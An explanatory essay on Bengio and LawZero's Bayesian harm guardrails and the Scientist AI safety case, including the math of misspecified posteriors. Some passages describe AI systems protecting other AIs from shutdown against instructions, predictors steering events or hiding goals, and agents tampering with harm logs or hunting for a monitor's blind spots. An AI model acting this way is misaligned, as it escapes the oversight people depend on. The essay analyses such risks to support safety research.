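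Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems. They note that some simple theories can fit a data set of any size and still predict harm from harmless actions.

### The exploding bandit

Their experiment used a bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown payouts. There were 10 arms, each labelled with 10 known bits, and another 10 hidden bits set the payouts. An arm's average reward was the number of positions in which its label and the hidden bits both had a 1, and each payout included random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible settings of the hidden bits was one theory, and the agent started with equal probabilities for all of them.

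The bandit exploded, ending the episode, if any single reward exceeded a threshold close to the average reward expected from the best arm. Bengio and colleagues chose this rule to imitate a user whose goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and also ended if the guardrail blocked every arm. They ran 10,000 episodes and compared four kinds of guardrail at several limits on the probability of an explosion.

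| Guardrail | Figure compared with the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Average probability of harm, weighted by the posterior | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Cautious theory | Harm under the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm | Blocked most actions, so few deaths and little reward |
| Credible set | Highest probability of harm in the set | Alpha near 0: blocked almost everything. Alpha near 1: blocked little, with frequent deaths |
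| Known truth | True probability of harm | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at 10% |

The guardrail with access to the truth failed so often at 10%, even though it obeyed its limit, because the limit applies to each action separately. If all 25 actions carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. To keep the risk for the whole episode below 5%, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.2%. With the credible set, the engineers would also have to add d, the chance that the truth drops out of the set. If d is 5% and the limit for each of the 25 actions is 0.2%, the total risk could be as high as about 10%.

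In the credible-set experiment, no tested setting made the agent both useful and covered by the theorem. The theorem holds with 95% confidence only if alpha is below 0.00005, and at values that low the agent did almost nothing. Raising alpha increased both reward and deaths, until at the 10% limit early deaths began to reduce the reward too. At middling values the credible set performed more like plain averaging, sometimes doing worse on both reward and deaths and sometimes better on both.

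In a separate test, the agent picked arms at random with no guardrail and no explosions, and Bengio and colleagues recorded how often the credible set's figure was at least as high as the true probability of harm. At larger values of alpha, this happened much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for arms with a true probability of harm of 0.5, the figure was usually too low when alpha was large, probably because most arms were fairly safe, so a theory fitted to a few noisy rewards tended to make an unusually dangerous arm look ordinary. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, so testing a guardrail by its average record could miss this failure.

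### Harm that is recorded wrongly

The theorem assumes that one of the theories correctly describes harm. Suppose the robot logs a collision whenever a switch in its bumper closes. One theory defines harm as a collision, and another defines it as the switch closing. While the switch works, the two theories predict the same log entries, so collecting more data leaves their relative probability at its prior value.

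If the switch breaks and the robot hits someone, the log shows no collision, as the theory about the switch predicted. Bayes' rule then moves probability away from the theory that describes actual harm. An agent that gains from risky actions could also break the switch, or steer towards situations where the log is unreliable.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If alpha is small enough, both theories probably stay in the credible set for as long as the recording works. If the true theory also counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. If the guardrail fails to block that attempt, it gives no protection afterward. The remedy also requires a very small alpha, which causes over-caution.

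### Asking for help

A cautious agent has trouble learning that a harmless action is harmless, because it won't try the action. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that learning by trying everything works only if every mistake can be repaired, and recommends a supervisor the agent can ask for help. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

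Researchers have designed algorithms that ask for help since at least the 1990s. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which Bengio and colleagues cite, describes an agent that keeps the most probable world models that together cover a fixed share of the posterior, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. When a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor choose the next action. If the mentor then crosses the corridor safely, theories that predicted disaster become less probable, so the agent learns from the crossing without taking the risk.

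Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They also proved that, with enough pessimism, the agent will probably never be the first to cause any event from a broad class, even if the designers never thought of that event. This result assumes that the agent's class of models includes the true world, and the exact calculation is intractable. The results on reward and asking describe the limit of infinite time, so they don't establish how many times the agent will ask before it becomes useful.

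Later work has sharpened the guarantees. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes a plan look risky. Its total shortfall against the best mentor provably grows more slowly than time, but a version that a computer could run remains future work. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a measure of how similar two situations are to guarantee high reward in worlds with irreversible mistakes. That bound gets exponentially worse with the number of features describing a situation. A mentor is most useful for tasks that someone already knows how to do safely, which excludes much of what people hope to get from very capable AI.

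### Can anyone check that the truth is in the class?

The Bayesian harm bound depends on realizability, the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true process and gives it a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay on the bound, argues that confirming realizability for a system with open-ended uses would require verifying that the class contains a theory that is right about every detail relevant to harm. That amounts to verifying that the world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the guarantee was meant to solve.

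The objection is convincing for a class that people write down by hand, like the robot's list of floors. It is weaker against a class containing every computer program, which might include the truth without anyone having to check. Bengio makes a similar argument, and Cohen and Hutter consider the assumption innocuous for a class of roughly that size. But the true program may then be very long and have a tiny prior, in which case the guardrail blocks almost every action. With 1,024 theories the system can act, but the class almost certainly omits the truth about any real environment. The problem is therefore more a trade-off than a circular argument, and neither the theorem nor the experiment identifies a class broad enough to contain the truth and small enough to let the system act.

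The theorem requires the hypothesis class to contain the process that actually generates the data. Bengio's argument for a broad class also supports a little less than that, because the class is supposed to contain the correct hypothesis "or at least the best hypothesis that a human could conceive". That best hypothesis may still omit the cause of an accident.

The proofs also exclude ordinary statistical models, because they work only for countable classes, those whose members can be numbered one by one. For example, the robot's engineers might allow the share of wet floors that look glossy to be any number between 0 and 1, and spread their prior smoothly over that range. Each exact value, including the true one, then has a prior of zero, so no positive alpha is small enough. Bengio and colleagues cite partial results for smooth families of models, and *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*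 describes this gap as one mathematicians could close.

Bengio and colleagues describe an approximately correct fallback for independent data when realizability fails, although the essay says there is none. The theories in the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth replace the true theory, and the posterior concentrates on them, though it may never settle on one if several are equally close. The inequality still holds, but it now limits the harm predicted by the closest theory. Closeness depends on predicting all the observations well, so the closest theory can still be badly wrong about a rare accident. A robot that knows only dry and wet floors will treat an oily floor as one of the two, and its bound will never exceed 5%, however slippery the oil is. Bengio and colleagues give no substitute for dependent data, which is the more realistic case.

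The bound may still hold when realizability fails, although the proof no longer applies. The guardrail needs only one theory in the credible set that predicts at least as much harm as the truth, and even a wrong theory will do. Testing has to establish whether the set contains such a theory. The underestimates for dangerous arms show that the set can lack one even when the truth is in the class.

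Besides over-caution, the open problems Bengio and colleagues list include computing the posteriors, searching for the cautious theory fast enough to check each action, turning an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability, and correcting for errors in the neural networks that would do the estimating. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the co-authors agreed that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part and described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" instead of a formal proof of safety.

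Bengio is more hopeful in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, because the estimates can approach the exact posterior with more computing power and no extra data. On this view, safety could improve as AI becomes more powerful. More computing power would reduce the approximation error, but the exact posterior still includes the theories about next Tuesday and can't include a theory outside the class. LawZero's later safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), also defines safety relative to the posterior and leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

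The open problem most closely related to realizability is how to use partial theories. Bengio and colleagues hope for bounds that need only a partial explanation, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, so no single theory has to be right about everything. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda, is one attempt to do without realizability. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, presents it as a response to the problem that an agent's initial hypotheses cannot include the true environment. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies a related setting in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and can leave some things unpredicted. For example, a robot's hypothesis might be that wet floors look glossy between 60% and 90% of the time, with no prediction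 about the lighting. Such a hypothesis is easier to get right but supports weaker guarantees. A technical review, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, judged the general guarantees proved so far for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak".

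## Does training a system only to predict rule out hidden goals?

A guardrail like this needs posterior probabilities, and for any realistic class of theories it would have to get them from a neural network. A large network might acquire goals of its own and underestimate harm whenever that served them, which is a problem explicit models were meant to avoid. In LawZero's 2026 safety case for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues argue that a network is very unlikely to do this if it learns only to explain a fixed set of data and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

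Bengio blames two stages of current training for hidden goals. A language model first learns to imitate human text. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio suggested that it also picks up human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for results, such as a user's approval, and a system that seeks results often does better if it gains resources and avoids shutdown. Scientist AI is meant to address the first problem by changing the data and the second by changing the training objective.

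### From raw text to a guarded answer

The first stage, contextualization, rewrites the training data. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a particular source wrote certain words at a certain time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset records only that the society made this claim in 2025. Whether the claim is true is a hidden variable, and the network has to estimate the probability that it is.

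Training forces the network to make that estimate, because whenever it explains why somebody wrote X, it must evaluate the truth of X as one possible cause. A second component, the Explainer, generates other possible causes, such as the writer's motives. A false claim need not become probable because a thousand people repeat it, since a shared misconception may explain their words better and fit the other evidence.

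Most questions about politics or psychology have no verified answers to train on. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts in the training data, mostly from mathematics and computing, are meant to teach the network what a factual statement looks like. People could then put questions about human affairs in the form of factual statements and get the network's own estimate instead of an imitation of what somebody would say.

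Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm for it. It will not always be obvious whether to classify a statement as factual or as a communication act. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, whereas the safety case treats published scientific theories as communication acts.

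The second stage trains the network, which LawZero calls the Predictor. It takes a statement and a context and outputs the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, given a broad prior over causal models of the world and the rewritten data. The training loss, a measure of error, must be zero when every answer equals the posterior and positive otherwise. Answers that equal the posterior can still be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call them "honest" in the narrow sense that they depend on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on what the answers would cause.

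At deployment, ordinary software around the Predictor, called the scaffold, decides what to release. It asks the Predictor how probable a designated harm is if the answer goes out and how probable it is if the scaffold withholds the answer. It then calculates

rise in risk = log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld)

and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%, and it estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 0.1%, the log-odds would rise from −6.9 to −0.8, and the scaffold would presumably return no prediction.

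The 30% is an average over theories, like the robot's 2.4%, whereas the 2024 bound used the highest risk under any credible theory. The rule also assumes that not answering is safe, which is wrong when, for example, a doctor asks a question in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis.

### Training that ignores consequences

The safety case depends on consequence-invariant training. Put simply, nothing in training may reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, for example that a published warning about a bank would start a run on it, but training must not favour a Predictor because its warnings start or prevent runs.

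A system rewarded for accurate predictions may act to make them come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game to be right. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier proposals for AI "oracles" had a similar problem. If training rewards an oracle for its future accuracy, it can gain by lying now, for example to obtain more computing power or to make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Training on a fixed dataset removes this incentive because the system's answers cannot change the data used to score them.

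The requirement also applies to the developers' own choices. If they save several versions of a Predictor and keep the one whose forecasts came true after release, they may be selecting for a Predictor that influences events. Taken strictly, the requirement also stops them from replacing a Predictor because its answers had bad effects, though a responsible company would want to do so. They can still add the actual outcomes to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

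Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. They consider every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. The property requires training to treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike. They prove that no such relabelling changes the exact posterior.

Their illustration is a marker that moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. The Predictor publishes a probability that the marker will move right, and within limits this becomes the true probability. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker to position 10 by making "right" more likely below 10 and "left" more likely above it. A Predictor with mirror symmetry cannot do this, because it would have to steer equally towards −10. But it can steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. Whether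 symmetry protects against a real harm depends on whether the harmful event has equally probable counterparts that the Predictor's language can describe, which they do not analyse.

They also require this symmetry only of the training process. A randomly initialized network makes asymmetric errors, so almost no Predictor would itself have the symmetry before training was complete. A trained Predictor could therefore still steer events, although nothing in its training would have rewarded it for doing so.

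Ordinary language models show that training only to predict may not rule out hidden goals. The first stage of their training also uses fixed text and gives no reward for consequences, yet Bengio holds it partly responsible for hidden goals. As evidence, he told 80,000 Hours about experiments in which AI systems protected other AIs from shutdown, against instructions. This behavior is hard to explain as reward-seeking but is very human. If he is right, ignoring consequences does not prevent hidden goals unless contextualization also prevents imitation, and no algorithm exists yet for that stage.

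### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm above a set limit, compared with never answering at all. They sort Predictors into "loss bands", each containing networks with about the same training loss, and prove that at every step of training

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

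R_shell is the highest share of dangerous Predictors in any band of randomly initialized networks. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. For example, if at most one network in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

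The proof is a few lines of algebra and requires only that some finite C_bad exists. That condition is easy to satisfy, because a share of one in a trillion cannot grow by more than a factor of a trillion. But with that factor, the bound is 1 and excludes nothing. The theorem is useful only if the initial share multiplied by C_bad is small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

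They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 users, each of whom has 100 conversational turns that matter for safety. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns in the dangerous direction. If each error is made by 1% of networks and the errors are independent, the share of networks that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

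Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small because the illustration treats the errors as independent. If one shared flaw, such as rating every affectionate reply as harmless, caused all 10,000 errors and occurred in one network in 1,000, the share would be 10^-3. Shared flaws are likely, because a neural network uses the same weights to answer similar questions.

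An appendix gives a more careful geometric version. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each question. Suppose there are a million questions and 10,000 of them matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely, on average 1% of the squared error falls on those 10,000, and the chance that 2% or more does is below about 10^-850. Bengio and colleagues warn that the advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which networks can vary widely with little increase in training loss.

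Bengio expressed the intuition to 80,000 Hours by asking, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" An ordinary one is harmless because it is incompetent, but R_shell has to be small even among random networks that predict as well as a trained one. Those networks would be competent, and they are too rare for anyone to estimate the dangerous share by sampling them. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors in the bands that training reaches. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the search could not prove that claim even if it found none.

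The argument for a small C_bad is that training has no signal pointing towards the dangerous networks. Training could still favour them by accident if they share some feature that makes training easier or predictions better. The ability to plan might be such a feature, since it would help a network predict people who plan. A developer could check whether training measurements, such as gradients, predict which networks in a band behave dangerously on a test. If they do, C_bad may be large.

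The parts of the safety case have quite different standing:

| Part of the safety case | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the framework |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if a finite C_bad exists |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued to be plausible |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior as computing power grows | Assumed |
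| The class of causal models includes a correct one | Assumed |
| The exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment | Assumed; developers must check it for each use |
| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning outside mathematics and science | Assumed, with informal arguments |

The assumption about a whole deployment is needed because the guardrail limits each answer separately, just as the bandit experiment limited each action. If the guardrail lets each answer raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the effects of 1,000 answers add up, the odds of harm increase about 22,000-fold, turning a risk of one in a million into about 2%. A developer could set a limit for the whole deployment and divide it among the answers, but would first have to show how their effects combine.

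### What the safety case excludes

"Dangerous" here means dangerous according to the posterior. If the data give no sign that floors can be oily, the posterior may put the risk of crossing a floor at 0.1%. A Predictor that reports 0.1% is honest and counts as safe in this respect, even if the robot comes to harm. Bengio and colleagues also set aside the possibility that someone has engineered the prior or the data to make the posterior itself steer events.

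The safety case doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, hostile queries, groups of interacting Predictors, or the safety of agents built on Predictor. LawZero's announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls it "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

These exclusions matter for the product LawZero intends to build first, a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' AI agents. An untrusted agent may search for actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that a fully adversarial contest is "hopeless", because every guardrail has some errors that an agent could find. The Predictor might still be a better monitor than another agent, since it would have less incentive to collude, but the theorem doesn't show that it would withstand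 attacks by the agent it monitors.

### Could goals come back in?

The most familiar objection is that a network trained to predict might still contain a planner with its own goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor will model agents, including deceptive ones, but they distinguish forecasting a plan from carrying it out. They argue that a hidden planner would have to either appear in the Predictor's explanations, where auditors could find it, or make coordinated errors about harm, which training penalizes.

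That penalty could be very small. The training loss is an average over many questions, and the design requires only that harm-related questions receive some minimum weight. If they receive 1% of the weight and the planner gives false answers to one in a million of them, those answers carry only a hundred-millionth of the total weight, so training may barely correct them. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is true at the exact posterior if the posterior is safe. But a Predictor that only approximates the posterior can be extremely accurate on average and wrong on the few questions that matter, so the reply still depends on such networks being rare.

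A network may also represent things it never puts into words. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI addresses part of the problem by letting people ask whether X is true, not merely what somebody would say about X. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They acknowledge that some internal beliefs may have no expression in language, but argue that these are dangerous only if they lead to coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

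The factual form might also come to mean something other than truth. In psychology, where verified facts are scarce, the network could learn to treat "X is true" as "careful writers assert X". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the ordinary meaning, because one underlying fact can explain many different texts and so accounts for the data more compactly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the likely failure is underconfidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. That failure would be safer, but a Predictor that had learned what careful writers assert could be confident and wrong wherever those writers were. The proposed tests compare the two forms directly and check whether answers stay the same when the question is paraphrased or translated. They could expose many misreadings, but might miss one that the network applies consistently.

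Even a Predictor with no goals can become part of a system that has them. The delivery robot's software could query the Predictor for the probability that the parcel will arrive on time if the robot crosses at each available speed, then choose the speed with the highest probability. The Predictor's answers would all be truthful, but the combined system would pursue punctual delivery. The imitation of people would not be hard to recover either, since Bengio and colleagues expect a good Predictor to retain enough information to reproduce an ordinary language model's next-word predictions.

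Bengio and colleagues reply that the goals would then be in explicit code, which people can audit and a guardrail can restrict. This is an improvement over goals hidden in weights, but the goal in the code may still be a bad one, and searching for actions that score highly on it also tends to find the Predictor's mistakes. Bengio's answer to 80,000 Hours was to use one network both to choose actions and to estimate harm, and to keep training from pushing the choice of actions into areas where the harm estimates are unreliable. He believes the same mathematics will give an agent similar guarantees, but the published safety case leaves that to future work. It also can't prevent someone from removing the guardrail, as Bengio acknowledges.

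### Cost, timing and evidence

Frontier laboratories may build much more capable agents before a Scientist AI is ready. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the design can catch up because it uses the same raw text, network architectures and computing techniques as current models. Training a Scientist AI should therefore cost about as much as training a comparable language model, so running one as an equally capable monitor would roughly double the computing bill. Bengio also expects better reasoning about causes to make a Scientist AI more capable than current systems, but there is no experimental evidence for this yet.

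The mathematical guarantees require training from scratch. Training a competitive model this way would cost billions of dollars, and at the time of the interview LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. The cheaper option is to continue training an existing language model with the new data and objective, which gives up the guarantees. Bengio still considers this worthwhile because an imperfect guardrail available soon could give researchers time to build a better one. That is reasonable, but the evidence that such a guardrail works would have to come from tests, as it does for other monitors.

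Bengio described two sets of experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would gradually retrain a larger existing model and measure whether it deceives less without losing ability. In early work, most openly available models scored worse on standard benchmarks after even a little retraining of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. This makes it hard to tell whether the new objective has reduced a model's real ability.

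As of late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no trained Scientist AI and no test results for the design, and there appears to be no published independent review of the safety case. The page does list an experiment in which existing language models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. LawZero's researchers say a model might use such disturbances to recognize that it is in training, but the experiment does not test whether Scientist AI would avoid hidden goals.

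Some basic components are still at an early stage. MATS's *LawZero*, which describes student research projects for winter 2027, lists a project to test whether contextualization reduces bias when some of the data come from unreliable AI agents. Researchers are also studying how to estimate a partly trained model's uncertainty in artificial environments. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

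## What happens to the probabilities when reality lies outside the model?

LawZero's safety case assumes that one of its causal models is correct, and the 2024 harm bound assumes that one of its theories is. If the assumption is false, Bayes' rule still returns probabilities that sum to one, and they usually become more extreme as data accumulate. The classic paper on this, *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966), shows that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the process that generates the data. If one hypothesis is closer to that process than all the others, its probability tends to 1 even though it is false.

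### The oily floor

Suppose someone has spilled oil on the delivery robot's floor. The model contains only dry floors, which look glossy 10% of the time, and wet floors, which look glossy 80% of the time. The oily floor looks glossy 35% of the time, so neither hypothesis is right. A glossy reading multiplies the odds in favour of "wet" by 8, and a matte reading multiplies the odds in favour of "dry" by 4.5. On average, one reading changes the log-odds in favour of "dry" by

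0.35 × ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.65 × ln(0.9/0.2) = −0.73 + 0.98 = 0.25

This equals the gap between two KL divergences. The oily floor's readings are 0.48 away from "wet" and 0.23 away from "dry".

The prior odds of 9 to 1 for "dry" give log-odds of 2.2. After 50 readings, the log-odds rise to 14.7 on average, which puts the probability of "wet" at about 4 in 10 million. The predicted risk of a collision at speed falls to 0.1%, the figure for a dry floor, so the robot drives at full speed on the oily floor.

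In about one run in eight, at least 22 of the first 50 readings happen to be glossy, and the robot slows down. After 500 readings, luck makes it slow down in fewer than one run in a thousand, so more data makes the error more likely.

On average, the readings favour "dry" if the oil looks glossy less than about 42% of the time, and the other hypothesis if it looks glossy more often. If the oil had looked glossy half the time, 50 readings would typically have left "dry" with a probability of about 5 in a million. The robot would then have crossed slowly and been safe because of a false belief. Which outcome occurs depends on how the oil looks, not on how slippery it is.

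At the tipping point, where the two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, Berk showed that the posterior may never settle on either. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) also gives conditions under which it does converge on one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that the posterior often strongly favours one hypothesis despite the tie. In its example, the model allows a coin to land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the real coin is fair. At any sample size n, there is a chance of about one in three or more that the posterior gives one of the two hypotheses a probability of about 2^(−√n/2) or less. After 400 tosses, that probability is about one in a thousand.

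The cautious guardrail described earlier fails on the oily floor too. On a wet floor, the expected reciprocal of the posterior for "wet" stayed at 10, which kept "wet" in the credible set. On oil the expected value after one reading is

0.35 × 2.125 + 0.65 × 41.5 = 27.7

so nothing holds "wet" in the credible set. With alpha at 0.005, it drops out after about 13 readings on average, and the guardrail's upper limit on the risk becomes 0.1%.

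### Near in prediction, far off in harm

Suppose crossing the oily floor at speed causes a collision 2% of the time, twice the engineers' limit. The robot has only two hypotheses, "wet" and "dry". "Wet" would lead to the right decision, but the posterior probability is higher for "dry" because that hypothesis predicts the gloss better.

Recording collisions may not correct this. If the robot logs one gloss reading and one outcome for every crossing at speed, the outcomes favour "wet" by an average of 0.02 × ln(0.05/0.001) + 0.98 × ln(0.95/0.999), or about 0.03 units of log-odds per crossing. The gloss readings favour "dry" by 0.25, more than eight times as much, so the posterior still becomes certain of "dry". KL divergence adds up predictive success over everything recorded, and most of what a robot records has little to do with accidents.

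The robot's engineers could model collisions separately, but rare events are hard to model accurately even then. Safety limits usually concern these events, which lie in the tails of a probability distribution. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) studies a family of methods that derive uncertainty from a rule for predicting future observations, and finds that inferences about the tails are especially sensitive to errors in that rule.

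### Intervals of the wrong width

A model can also include the right answer among its hypotheses and still give the wrong level of confidence in it. Suppose the engineers measure the robot's braking distance. They model individual stops as varying around an unknown average with a standard deviation of 1 cm, but the real figure is 3 cm. After 100 stops, the 95% credible interval, the range that contains the average with probability 0.95 under the model, extends about 0.2 cm either side of the estimate. It should extend about 0.6 cm, because the estimate really varies three times as much as the model implies. Intervals calculated with the 1 cm figure contain the true average only about 49% of the time.

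Collecting more stops doesn't help, because the interval and the real error shrink at the same rate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved the general result behind this in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on a good estimate of the KL-nearest parameter. But the curve's width depends on the model's assumptions about noise, and may not match how much the estimate varies between data sets. Using a normal model like the one above, they show that coverage, the share of intervals that contain the target, can be arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1. If real stops varied less than the model assumes, the intervals would be too wide.

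So a misspecified posterior can be wrong about the value, as on the oily floor, or about the margin of error, as with the brakes. In the second case, the error is in the credible interval, which a Bayesian system uses to report its own uncertainty.

### When the posterior misses the best available model

The theorems showing that a wrong model leads to the best hypothesis in its class, as Berk's result might suggest, require certain conditions. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments show how badly an ordinary regression can behave when those conditions don't hold.

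The experiment used simulated data in which an outcome depended weakly on four variables, plus noise. The candidate models used the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50 variables, and a prior gave each model some probability. Every model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. In the misspecified version, a fair coin decided whether each data point was "easy", with every variable and the outcome exactly zero, or had noise with twice the variance used in the control experiment. This kept the overall noise variance the same. In both versions, the best available model therefore used the four relevant variables with the correct coefficients.

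In the control experiment, where the noise really was constant, Bayesian inference performed very well. In the misspecified version, it put most of the posterior on models with far too many variables. Up to a sample size of about 100, its squared prediction error was around three times that of the best model, and its estimate of that error was too low. It recovered with more data, but this took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 variables instead of 50, and they suspect that with infinitely many it would never recover.

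Easy points, which lie exactly on the correct line, favor overfitting. A model with many variables can fit the noisy points closely, which gives it a low estimate of the noise. This low estimate greatly raises the probability the model assigns to the easy points, because they have no noise. The model predicts the other points worse, but this lowers the total probability of the data by less than the easy points raise it. The posterior average over many bad models then assigns the data a higher probability than the best single model does, even though it predicts the outcome poorly.

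Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. Adding a little noise to the easy points reduced the effect but did not remove it. Standard alternatives such as cross-validation also had severe problems on these data, so the failure was not specific to Bayesian methods.

### Turning down the evidence

Their repair is to give the data less weight. The tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power, the learning rate η:

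tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. To choose η, the SafeBayes algorithm goes through the data in order. At each point it calculates how well a hypothesis drawn at random from the current tempered posterior would predict the next observation, on average. It then picks the η with the best total. Because it scores hypotheses individually, it doesn't favor an η just because the average of the hypotheses predicts well when the individual hypotheses don't. In the misspecified experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as in the control to reach a given accuracy, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods failed.

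In the braking example, tempering with a learning rate of 1/9, the ratio of the assumed variance to the real one, makes the interval three times as wide and restores 95% coverage. The engineers would have to estimate that ratio from the data.

Lowering the learning rate doesn't solve the oily-floor problem. With η = 0.1, the probability of "wet" after 50 readings is about 3% instead of 4 in 10 million, but after 500 readings it falls to 4 in 10 million again. Even 3% is below the 10% prior, at which the robot already drives at speed. As long as the readings favour "dry", no positive learning rate will slow the robot down. SafeBayes is also designed to converge on the KL-nearest hypothesis, so even if it worked as intended, the robot would still become certain that this floor is dry.

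McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved a general version of this limit. Tempering can improve predictions in small samples, but once the posterior has concentrated, all learning rates within a fixed positive range give almost the same predictions, because each amounts to predicting from the single nearest hypothesis. If that hypothesis is badly calibrated, the predictions will be too, whichever of these learning rates is used.

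### How the repairs compare

In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin (2020) used simulated data to test four ways of setting η. One of them, calibration by resampling, repeatedly redraws the data set and adjusts η until about 95% of the resulting intervals contain the original estimate. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% regions in the most severe versions of a linear and a logistic regression problem. In the linear regression, the noise depended strongly on one of the variables. The logistic regression estimated how much a medical measure must improve before patients report feeling better, but the assumed curve had the wrong shape.

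| Method of setting η | Linear, 100 points | Linear, 400 points | Logistic, 100 points | Logistic, 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by resampling | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Matching the expected information gain | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Matching a bootstrap distribution | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |

In the linear problem, the nearest model had the right coefficients and only the width of the intervals was wrong, so a well-chosen η could correct it. In the logistic problem, the nearest model implied the wrong threshold. More data shrank the intervals around that wrong value, and coverage fell from about 74% to about 25% with every method. With milder misspecification, including most cases of oddly shaped noise, all four methods did reasonably well. The ranking of the methods also depends on the problem. The method that matches a bootstrap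 distribution did worst in the linear regression but kept its 95% coverage throughout a simpler test like the braking example.

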